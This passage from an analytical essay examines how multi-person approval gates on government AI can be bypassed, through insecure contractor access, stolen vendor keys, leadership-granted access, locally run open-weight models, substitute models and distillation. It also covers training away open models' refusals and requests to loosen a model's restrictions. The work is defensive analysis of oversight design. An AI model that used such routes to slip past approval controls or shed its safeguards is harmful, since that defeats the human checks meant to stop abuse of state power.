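The natural remedy is to add a second person, as Microsoft did in its maintenance sessions with foreign engineers. The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft has engineers around the world, including in China. From about 2016, Microsoft therefore paired its foreign engineers with "digital escorts", Americans who held security clearances.

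An engineer would take on a repair job, meet the escort in a video call and send commands, which the escort would enter into the department's systems. These systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which includes material that directly supports military operations.

Every change formally required two people, but ProPublica found that many escorts could not tell what the commands would do. One staffing company advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, asking for a Secret clearance but listing technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers and developers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the escort system, said that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, the escort "would have no idea". Federal guidance on maintenance by uncleared or foreign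 staff already said that escorts should be technically qualified.

The escort had to enter the engineer's commands but did not have to understand or agree with them. Counting both people would have put the effective threshold at two, although the engineer alone could decide what happened. An authorization gate can fail in the same way if three officials approve a technical change that none of them can read, because the engineer who wrote it has then made the decision alone.

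Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that the escorts received training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said that these and other safeguards, such as audit logs, left minimal risk. This defence has some merit, because ProPublica did not identify any attack through the escort system, and an engineer who must work in front of a witness leaves more evidence than Snowden did. But that evidence mostly helps after an attack. One escort was sure that somebody would catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage.

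The department's own oversight did not uncover the problem. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement to the government, but John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, told reporters that he hadn't known about it and probably should have. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers. The Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* nevertheless describes the programme as designed to comply with contracting rules. Microsoft could have followed the rules on escorts without telling the department where the people giving the instructions lived.

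Hegseth ended the use of Chinese nationals in August 2025 and ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation into whether anyone had tampered with the systems. ProPublica reports that new rules issued in September exclude staff from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to. Logs must identify the engineer and the escort and record the commands. The qualification rule does more than the ban to repair the underlying weakness, because an American engineer can also send a harmful command to an escort who doesn't understand it. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used a similar escort arrangement on a cloud service for civilian agencies, including the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

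### A key stolen from the vendor

People outside a contractor can also gain its privileges. The US Treasury's central offices used software from BeyondTrust that lets support staff control a user's computer remotely. On 8 December 2024, BeyondTrust told the Treasury that an intruder had obtained a digital key that protected the service. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee later that month, the Treasury said the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, reach employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. It blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but China denied involvement.

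BeyondTrust had noticed unusual activity on 2 December, and it eventually counted 17 affected customers. The attack did not require anyone at either organisation to be disloyal, so better staff vetting would not have prevented it. BeyondTrust failed to protect a key that gave anyone who held it access to customers' systems. The Treasury depended on BeyondTrust to guard that key and to notice when somebody else was using it.

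Remote support is a particular problem for approval schemes because approvers use ordinary computers that support tools can control. Suppose five officials approve commands by clicking a button on their office computers, and three approvals are enough. An intruder who controlled the support tool could click for three of them, and the gate would record three valid approvals. The quorum would not stop the intruder unless each approval also required something the intruder could not reach through the computer, such as a physical token in the official's pocket.

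### When the leadership grants the access

The NSA, Opexus and the Treasury would have cut off the access if they had understood in time how somebody was using it. In 2025, however, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) received access to federal systems because the leadership wanted them to have it.

President Trump established DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The government justified this access by saying that DOGE had to modernise old software and find fraud and waste. This is a serious argument, because engineers can't repair a system they can't open, and anyone looking for improper payments has to compare payment records.

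The Treasury gave Marko Elez, an employee working with DOGE, access to systems that pay the government's bills. A Treasury official later told a federal court that staff had mistakenly given him permission to change one database as well as read it, and had found no sign that he used it to make changes. Judge Jeannette Vargas in New York found that the department had granted access in a rushed and chaotic way. In February 2025 she barred DOGE staff from the payment records, then relaxed the ban over the following months as individuals completed training and vetting.

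The dispute at the Social Security Administration, which holds personal records on nearly everyone in the country, reached the Supreme Court. The Privacy Act lets an agency share such records with its own staff if they need them for their duties. In spring 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland found that DOGE's access probably broke the law, because the government had not explained why the team needed almost unlimited access to records that identified people. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended her order limiting DOGE's access, with three justices dissenting, so the team could use the records while the case continued.

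That August a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the region threw out a separate injunction covering the Treasury, the Education Department and the government's personnel office. Both decisions concerned interim protection, and neither finally settled whether the access was lawful. But they make it harder to persuade a court to cut off access before a full hearing if an agency's leaders have approved it. A full hearing could take years, while an authorization gate would need protection within hours.

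Later disclosures suggest the concern about oversight was reasonable. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the agency's main database of Social Security numbers into a cloud environment without independent security monitoring. The agency replied that the environment was long established and walled off from the internet, and that it knew of no breach. If Borges was right, people with approved access had created something like an undeclared deployment, but of data rather than a model. In January 2026 the government corrected some of its earlier statements to the Maryland court, acknowledging that team members had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had shared.

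Most protections against insiders would have done little here. A search for unauthorized accounts won't find accounts that the agency's head has authorized. Security officers can report an unusual download, but their reports go to the people who ordered the work. Even an official who can refuse access may lose the job. Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left in February 2025 after a disagreement over DOGE's access to records, according to press reports. Her replacement, Leland Dudek, was a lower-ranking official whom the agency had put on leave for cooperating with DOGE.

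The DOGE lawsuits show that a government can quickly create privileged accounts when its leadership wants them, and that courts are slow to respond. They are not evidence of a plot to seize power, because DOGE's staff were mostly government employees and the lawsuits were about privacy and administrative procedure.

### OpenAI's engineers and the combatant commands

Military AI brings vendor engineers closer to operations than the contractors at Opexus or Microsoft were. A contract amendment between OpenAI and the Defense Department, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff install and use OpenAI's system. The Intercept sued for the records and published the amendment's terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant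 commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a function such as cyber operations.

This clause specifies where the engineers may work, but not what accounts they will have. An engineer who only teaches officers to write better prompts poses little danger to an approval gate. One who installs updates, connects the model to new data or repairs the gate would have the kind of access that Muneeb Akhter had, in a system that might direct weapons. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might specify the engineers' access, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, although it was still waiting for those companies' agreements for classified networks.

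Officers who supervise such an engineer may, like Microsoft's escorts, be watching work they cannot assess. The escort rules of September 2025 may not help, because they concern the supervision of foreign staff, and a cleared American engineer could work without comparable supervision.

The contract records also contain two documents in which the department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the department both say that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. OpenAI adds that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The drafts still illustrate how a request to loosen a restriction could reach an engineer as ordinary customer support. An officer might report that the system keeps blocking legitimate work and ask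 for a fix. The engineer's job is to fix such problems, and they may have no way of checking what the work is.

### Three threats from the same account

Suppose a gate requires approval from three of five officials, but one vendor engineer at a military headquarters can change its settings alone. The engineer might misuse the account, as Snowden and the Akhter brothers misused theirs. An outsider might steal the engineer's credentials and change the settings without any insider's cooperation. Or a commander might tell the engineer to suspend the gate for an urgent operation, and the engineer might comply out of sympathy, for fear of losing the contract, or because the order sounds lawful.

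| Threat | Insiders who must knowingly take part | Defences that address it | Defences that do little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disloyal contractor | 1 | A qualified second administrator, narrow permissions, prompt removal of access | Passwords and other login checks |
| Outsider using the contractor's account | 0 | Physical login tokens, short-lived credentials, alerts on unusual use | Background checks |
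| Official directing a willing contractor | 2 | Approvals and logs outside the official's control | Vetting, and logs that only the official's staff can read |

A control that works well against one threat can fail against another. A second administrator might have stopped Muneeb Akhter, but would be little use against a commander who can give orders to both administrators or ask the vendor to send someone more cooperative. Approval from the vendor's head office would be harder for the commander to obtain, but it would not stop someone using a stolen key that bypasses the approval process.

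The directed contractor needs the most people but may still be the hardest to catch, because the account and the engineer are genuine and the request comes from someone entitled to make requests. There is also the least evidence for this threat. None of the incidents above involved an official using a willing contractor to get around an approval rule. DOGE comes closest because its access came from the top, but its staff worked for the government and had the leadership's open support. People would discover such a case only if a participant talked or someone outside the chain of command could see the logs, so the shortage of known cases doesn't show that the threat is small.

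Forethought's argument about human refusal also applies to the engineer who maintains the gate. The engineer can refuse to switch it off, and their employer may support them. But a headquarters might have only one engineer with the right account. For the refusal to matter, the gate must also alert someone outside the command when its settings change, and that person must be able to intervene before the operation ends. An inspector general would be an obvious choice, although President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

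## Can any approval scheme cover a model whose weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights on the internet, a faction can download them without a cooperative engineer, a stolen account or the vendor's permission. Nobody can refuse the faction a copy or take one back. An approval scheme can still restrain what people do with the model, but only by controlling the other things a government's AI system needs, such as records, credentials and links to weapons.

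### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can delete its own download page, but not the copies that other people have saved or reposted. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

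The developer can still set legal terms for using the weights through a licence. A company that fears lawsuits may obey those terms. A faction inside a government has less to fear, because the developer would have to discover the breach and then sue, possibly in the courts of the country whose officials committed it. The model would keep running during the lawsuit. Some licences do not limit use at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as unrestricted and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as restricted.

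A downloaded copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but anyone who controls the weights can train them away. Those refusals may be weak to begin with. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the safeguards on Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 did not block offensive cyber work in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. A developer that cared more about refusals could presumably make them harder to remove, though AISI says people with the weights can often reverse this kind of training easily.

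An approval rule can therefore cover the weights themselves only before release. A developer could require several people to approve publication, or a government could require tests first. The United States does little of this now. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Krikorian writes in his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. A ban would not have recalled the weights people already had or directly bound publishers in China.

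### What armed forces have done with public models

In November 2024, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, whose usage policy had until then ruled out military work. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Oracle. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians search aircraft maintenance documents. Any of the agencies could already have downloaded Llama, so the announcement changed only what they were allowed to do.

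In May 2026, the Defense Department admitted eight companies to its classified networks, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection, which both publish open-weight models. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called open source a new effort for the department and said it wanted several suppliers of both open and closed models, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

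These agreements do not prove that anyone is running an open model on those networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had full authorization yet. Reflection had no public model when it signed, and unveiled its first, Beam, on 5 October (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) raised the question of what Congress and the public learn about how the department uses these tools. Very little about its use of the open models is on the public record.

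Commercial suppliers are preparing for more of this work. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes a product that lets agencies adapt open-weight models on classified and isolated networks and keep the resulting weights. An agency would have to buy and install the product before it counted as a deployment.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. The researchers described an experiment in their paper and did not disclose whether any military unit used ChatBIT. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized and broke its policy, but it could do little else because the researchers already had the model's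 weights.

In October 2025, Reuters described a much larger body of research papers, patents and purchasing documents that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Patents and tenders show what people want to build or buy, and Norinco's display was partly advertising. The clearest report of actual use came in March 2025, when the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military hospital had approved a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors.

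The public record strongly supports the claim that militaries can obtain and adapt models whose weights are public, and that several want to. It contains much less about weapons or command systems that depend on them. Secrecy would also keep such systems out of the public record, so the absence of confirmed combat use is weak evidence that there is none.

### How far behind are the public models?

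A faction that downloads an open model gets a weaker one than the best closed model available at the time. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open one matching it.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. This standard is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it won at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. Epoch made these comparisons by recalculating the scores many times from resampled test results, to account for uncertainty. When it required the open model's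 score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and had them carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. The results also do not show whether a model that stalled lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI notes that the networks lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

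Newer figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its research, put the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared general ability on another composite index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model.

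| Measure | Date | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, many tests | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, another index | 3 months (6 for the leading US model) |

These numbers may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased. The lag may be growing as well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests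 that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because their developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies are making it harder to train on the outputs of American models. That is a projection, and K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days does not yet support it.

The exact length of the lag between closed and public models matters less for an approval gate than it may seem. A ministry's best model keeps improving, but the difficulty of a particular act may stay about the same. If a closed model first became able in January to sort a country's telephone records by political sympathy, and the lag is six months, a public model could do it by July. From then on, the faction could avoid the gate on the closed model by using the public one.

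Mozilla has converted the lag into the length of the tasks that models can complete, using measurements by the research organisation METR. With a lag of *L* months, and a closed frontier on which task length doubles every *D* months, the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/D} = 2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

On this estimate, when the closed model can complete a job that takes a person twelve hours, the open model can complete one that takes a person about seven hours. That is a handicap for a complicated operation, but it matters less if the faction can divide the work into shorter pieces or if people do the difficult parts.

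An average can also hide tasks on which public models don't lag at all. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on a test of financial research. The test is commercial, but an official might also want to trace a political opponent's money through records. A defender would have to test public models on the act in question rather than rely on a general score.

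### One server is enough

To run a model at a useful speed, its owner needs to load the weights into the memory of accelerators, the processors that do most AI calculations. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

$$M \approx N \times b$$

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte (TB) if each parameter is stored in one byte, or 0.5 TB at half a byte. Storing the parameters less precisely saves space but can make the model's answers somewhat worse.

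The owner also has to leave room for working memory. The model stores intermediate results there for all the text it is handling, so the amount needed grows with the length of the documents and the number of simultaneous users. The table shows how much memory a one-trillion-parameter model would leave free on four generations of Nvidia server, each with eight accelerators.

| Accelerators | Total memory | Left over at 1 byte | Left over at half a byte |
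| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × H100 | 0.64 TB | Does not fit | 0.14 TB |
| 8 × H200 | 1.13 TB | 0.13 TB | 0.63 TB |
| 8 × B200 | 1.44 TB | 0.44 TB | 0.94 TB |
| 8 × B300 | about 2.1 TB | about 1.1 TB | about 1.6 TB |

One current server can hold a leading open model and still have enough memory left for a small team to use it. Raschka lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take 1.1 TB of memory at one byte each. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of them at each step, which reduces the calculation but not the memory required, because the next step may need different parameters.

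A server like this costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a ministry could hide in a routine equipment budget. Older or smaller models need less hardware. ChatBIT's base model had 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single accelerator. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

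A single server would be slow if hundreds of analysts used it at once, so it cannot replace an official deployment that serves thousands of staff. A faction that wanted AI to replace an entire bureaucracy would need a data centre, but a faction that wanted a target list or a plan might need a single server for only a few days. Someone would have to buy, install and maintain the server, and one competent administrator could do the technical part.

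### Does this make approval gates futile?

If any official can download a capable model and run it on one machine, requiring three of five signatures to use the official model may, for some acts, only inconvenience people who follow the rules.

Requiring approval to use the government's own model does little to prevent acts that a public model makes possible. The clearest example is a cyberattack on an outside target, because the attacker needs little beyond the model, a computer and an internet connection. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mass production of propaganda is similar. Approval may do more, for a time, where an act needs an ability that no public model has yet. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged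 GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Most abuses of government power need something that belongs to the government. A downloaded model comes without tax files, intercepted messages, passwords to ministry systems or a link to a drone. If *S(a)* is the set of groups that can between them supply the hardware, the data and the connections for an act *a*, then the number of people needed for the public-model route is

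$$n_{\text{public}}(a) = \min_{G \in S(a)} |G|$$

where |*G*| is the number of people in the group. Nobody has to supply the weights, so they add no one to the count. Everything depends on who controls the rest.

Suppose drones accept an order only if it carries digital signatures from three of five officials, each of whom keeps a signing key on a separate physical token. A faction with its own copy of Kimi would still need three signatures, as would anyone using the official model or writing the order by hand. If the ministry's staff instead needed approval only to use the official model, and the drones accepted anything sent from the right account, one person with that account and a downloaded model could give the order.

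An approval rule that has to work even when model weights are public should therefore control the weapon or the database, not only the conversation with the AI. The Salesforce product applies a version of this idea to data, using permissions that determine who and what may view or act on each piece of information. Such permissions can apply to any model that requests the data, as long as the request has to pass through them.

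Data is harder to protect in this way than a weapon. Records can be copied, just like weights, and after one approved export, controls on the database no longer protect the copied records. DOGE's alleged copy of the Social Security database would be an example. An old list of names and addresses may be enough for mass arrests, though a faction that wanted to track people from week to week would need continuing access, because a stolen copy of tax records goes out of date.

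Many officials also already have legitimate access. An analyst who may look up any taxpayer can feed the results to an unguarded model without asking for new permissions. The work of reading the files used to limit what one analyst could do with that access, but a public model removes much of that limit. The database's owner could require more approvals as the number of records requested grows, so that one person may open 20 files but not 200,000. That would protect better against a sudden mass search than against a patient official who collects a few hundred files a day.

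Three officials who sign a drone order can see the order, but perhaps not the model that proposed it or the evidence the model used. Requiring their approval would prevent one person from acting alone, but they could still approve targets chosen by an unofficial system without knowing it. They could demand the source of every proposal, but the faction could lie, and the officials would need records from outside its control to detect the lie.

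### Why a government might still want open weights

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was largely about the power a supplier has over a model through its training or after the sale. A government can avoid much of this problem by using a model whose weights are public. AISI notes that the provider cannot change or retire a copy that the user hosts. An order like the one that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer would not have stopped a foreign ministry from running a model it had downloaded. The vendor's administrators also lose access to the deployment, unless the government invites them to maintain it.

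In exchange, the government loses the vendor as an outside check. The loss is small if the check was only a usage policy clause that the vendor could not enforce technically, as with Claude Gov. It would be larger if the vendor could block requests as officials made them.

Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders can inspect them. Reflection argues in its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, that this improves safety because more researchers can find weaknesses and improve the safeguards. If a government uses an open model, an inspector can test the same file for months without asking the vendor for access or revealing the tests. The inspector can also compare the digital fingerprint of the ministry's file with that of the published one, and a match would show that nobody in the ministry had altered the weights.

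Public weights allow only limited inspection. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can therefore study what the model does, but have less evidence about where a behaviour came from. Weights are also hard to interpret, so someone who trained a hidden loyalty into a model before publishing it might still get it past many testers. This is one reason to worry about using Chinese models for sensitive work, even on isolated machines. *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Western banks are reluctant to use highly capable Chinese models because of security risks, and that Reflection hopes to provide an alternative. Officials who were already breaking the approval rules might be less cautious about using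 the Chinese models.

Courts and legislatures could benefit most from public weights. A parliamentary committee that wants to know how a ministry's closed model responds to certain instructions has to ask the ministry or the vendor. If the model is public, the committee can hire its own experts to run it. It could repeat the ministry's requests to check whether officials have described the answers honestly, and use the same model to help it read thousands of pages of evidence. Forethought's warning about a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems applies less when judges and opposition parties have comparable ones. The executive will still have an advantage if it also has closed models that are several months ahead.

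The committee can download the model, but to repeat an official decision it must also know the exact version, the instructions and the data. If the ministry has trained the model further on secret material, the public file is a different model, and its fingerprint won't match that of the ministry's version. A law could require the ministry to deposit each altered version with an inspector who has the necessary clearance. Without such a rule, a government could advertise that it uses a model open to inspection while running a version that nobody outside the government has inspected.

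A government that banned official use of open models would give up their benefits without stopping the faction from downloading them. But once a ministry has approved an open model for its classified network, bought suitable servers and written the software that connects the model to its records, a second copy needs much less work and looks like ordinary equipment. The ministry can limit this risk by giving credentials for the records and weapons to one registered deployment at a time, so that a second installation starts without access to either.

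## Does it help to gate one model when others can do the same work?

Even if a government guards one model perfectly, officials can get around the approvals if it has bought a second model that does the same job. The United States unintentionally showed how easily one model can replace another in 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and the Defense Department had to find other models during a war with Iran.

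The episode is only an indirect test of bypassing an approval gate, because the government changed suppliers openly and with its full authority. It does show which parts of a replacement take minutes and which take months.

### Civilian agencies cut access within days

Trump posted his order on the afternoon of Friday 27 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, some agencies acted the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on a shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of that week.

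Cutting off access to a model is much easier than replacing the work people did with it. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so the department had not yet worked out what relied on Claude. The court record contains little about what most agencies used instead, but one contractor with a multi-million-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

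Some agencies soon returned to Anthropic. Judge Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, and in April the press reported that NASA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos, a few weeks after ending at least some of its access. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the General Services Administration agreed to a new discount deal for Claude on 27 October. Anthropic says weekly use of its government version has grown about eightfold since February, but nobody has independently verified that figure.

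### The Pentagon took about seven months

The Defense Department set itself a longer deadline of 180 days. In early March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within that time, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline for their defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical operations with "no viable alternative".

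Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, but the department almost immediately found companies willing to replace it. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the blacklisting. Elon Musk's xAI had already signed one for its Grok model, although ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* cites doubts that Grok could do everything Claude did. Defence start-ups also began replacing Claude within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

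Installing a new model was also quick. A source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called it "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The work around the model was slower. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, shows why. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, drawing on BBC reporting, describes analysts using Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets. The technology also helped prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

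Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Engineers have to test each one on a new model, because instructions that work well for one model may work badly for another. Security staff then have to approve the changed system, and users have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

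| Step | Time | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign a rival supplier | Hours | OpenAI's announcement |
| Install another model | Minutes, by one account | Scientific American |
| Begin moving Iran operations off Claude | More than a month | Pentagon estimate, March |
| Recertify a replaced system | 12 to 18 months | A contractor's forecast, March |
| End use across the department | About seven months | Pentagon statement, October |

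The third row comes from Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The contractor's forecast, from Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, was too pessimistic for at least some systems, perhaps because the department hurried the approvals. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

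Accounts conflict on when the department stopped using Anthropic's products. On 10 September Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". Michael expected to finish that month, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said that staff had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it had been embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

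Both sides could be partly right if Maven's main workflows had moved while some users kept another route to Claude. Michael had a reason to describe the transition as smooth, and the BBC's sources included contractors who may have preferred Claude. In November a television interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his answer, which began "Not for sort of war activities". That answer is narrower than the department's October statement and leaves open whether some office still uses Claude for other purposes.

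Seven months is therefore a poor measure of technical difficulty, since some users stalled because they liked Claude or expected the two sides to settle. Even though the government wanted the model gone, it had trouble confirming its removal. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

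### A faction would not have to replace everything

An armed force that switches models has to keep thousands of people working, but a faction might need only one workflow for a few weeks, such as sorting intercepted messages by political loyalty. The faction could accept more errors than certification would allow, and it could ignore certification altogether if it ran the substitute model on its own hardware. If it needed a classified network, someone would still have to connect the substitute to the data.

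Much of that slow work is now finished for the Pentagon's networks. Michael says the department's mistake was to rely on one model, whoever made it, because the leading model changes so often. He reports that Maven's users have tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the eight agreements of May 2026 are meant to prevent dependence on any one supplier. An organisation that can change models quickly when a supplier fails can also do so to avoid an approval gate.

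Suppose a ministry has three models that can all perform the same act, each with the necessary data and connections and each behind its own gate. If two of the gates require three approvers and the third requires one, the effective threshold is one. The ministry may not notice that it lowered the threshold when it added the third model for routine office work.

### Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers

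If no available substitute is good enough, someone might improve one by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The developer sends many questions or tasks to the stronger model (the teacher), stores its answers, and trains the weaker model (the student) until it tends to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model without permission is contentious.

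A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token it could choose. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, training can compare them directly with the student's. Let *x* be the question, *y<sub>t</sub>* the token at position *t* of the answer, *y<sub><t</sub>* the answer so far, *p* the teacher's probabilities, and *q<sub>θ</sub>* those of a student with weights *θ*. For one answer, training minimises

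$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta)=\sum_t\sum_v p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *v* runs over all possible tokens. The sum is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher.

A customer of a commercial service often gets only text. The developer then treats the teacher's answer as the correct one and trains the student to make it more likely:

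$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the teacher is completing a sentence about when a convoy will arrive, and gives Monday a probability of 60 per cent, Tuesday 30 and Friday 10. The first method passes on all three probabilities, while the second passes on only the day the teacher writes, such as Monday. If the developer sampled the teacher many times, the share of answers naming each day would approach those probabilities, so text alone can convey the same information but needs more queries.

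On 23 February 2026, four days before Trump's order, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in violation of its terms and its ban on access from China. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

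The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic said it had identified them through internet addresses, request records and information from other companies, but did not publish the underlying logs. It also had a commercial interest in the accusation and used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic reported the number of exchanges, but not how much the three companies' models improved.

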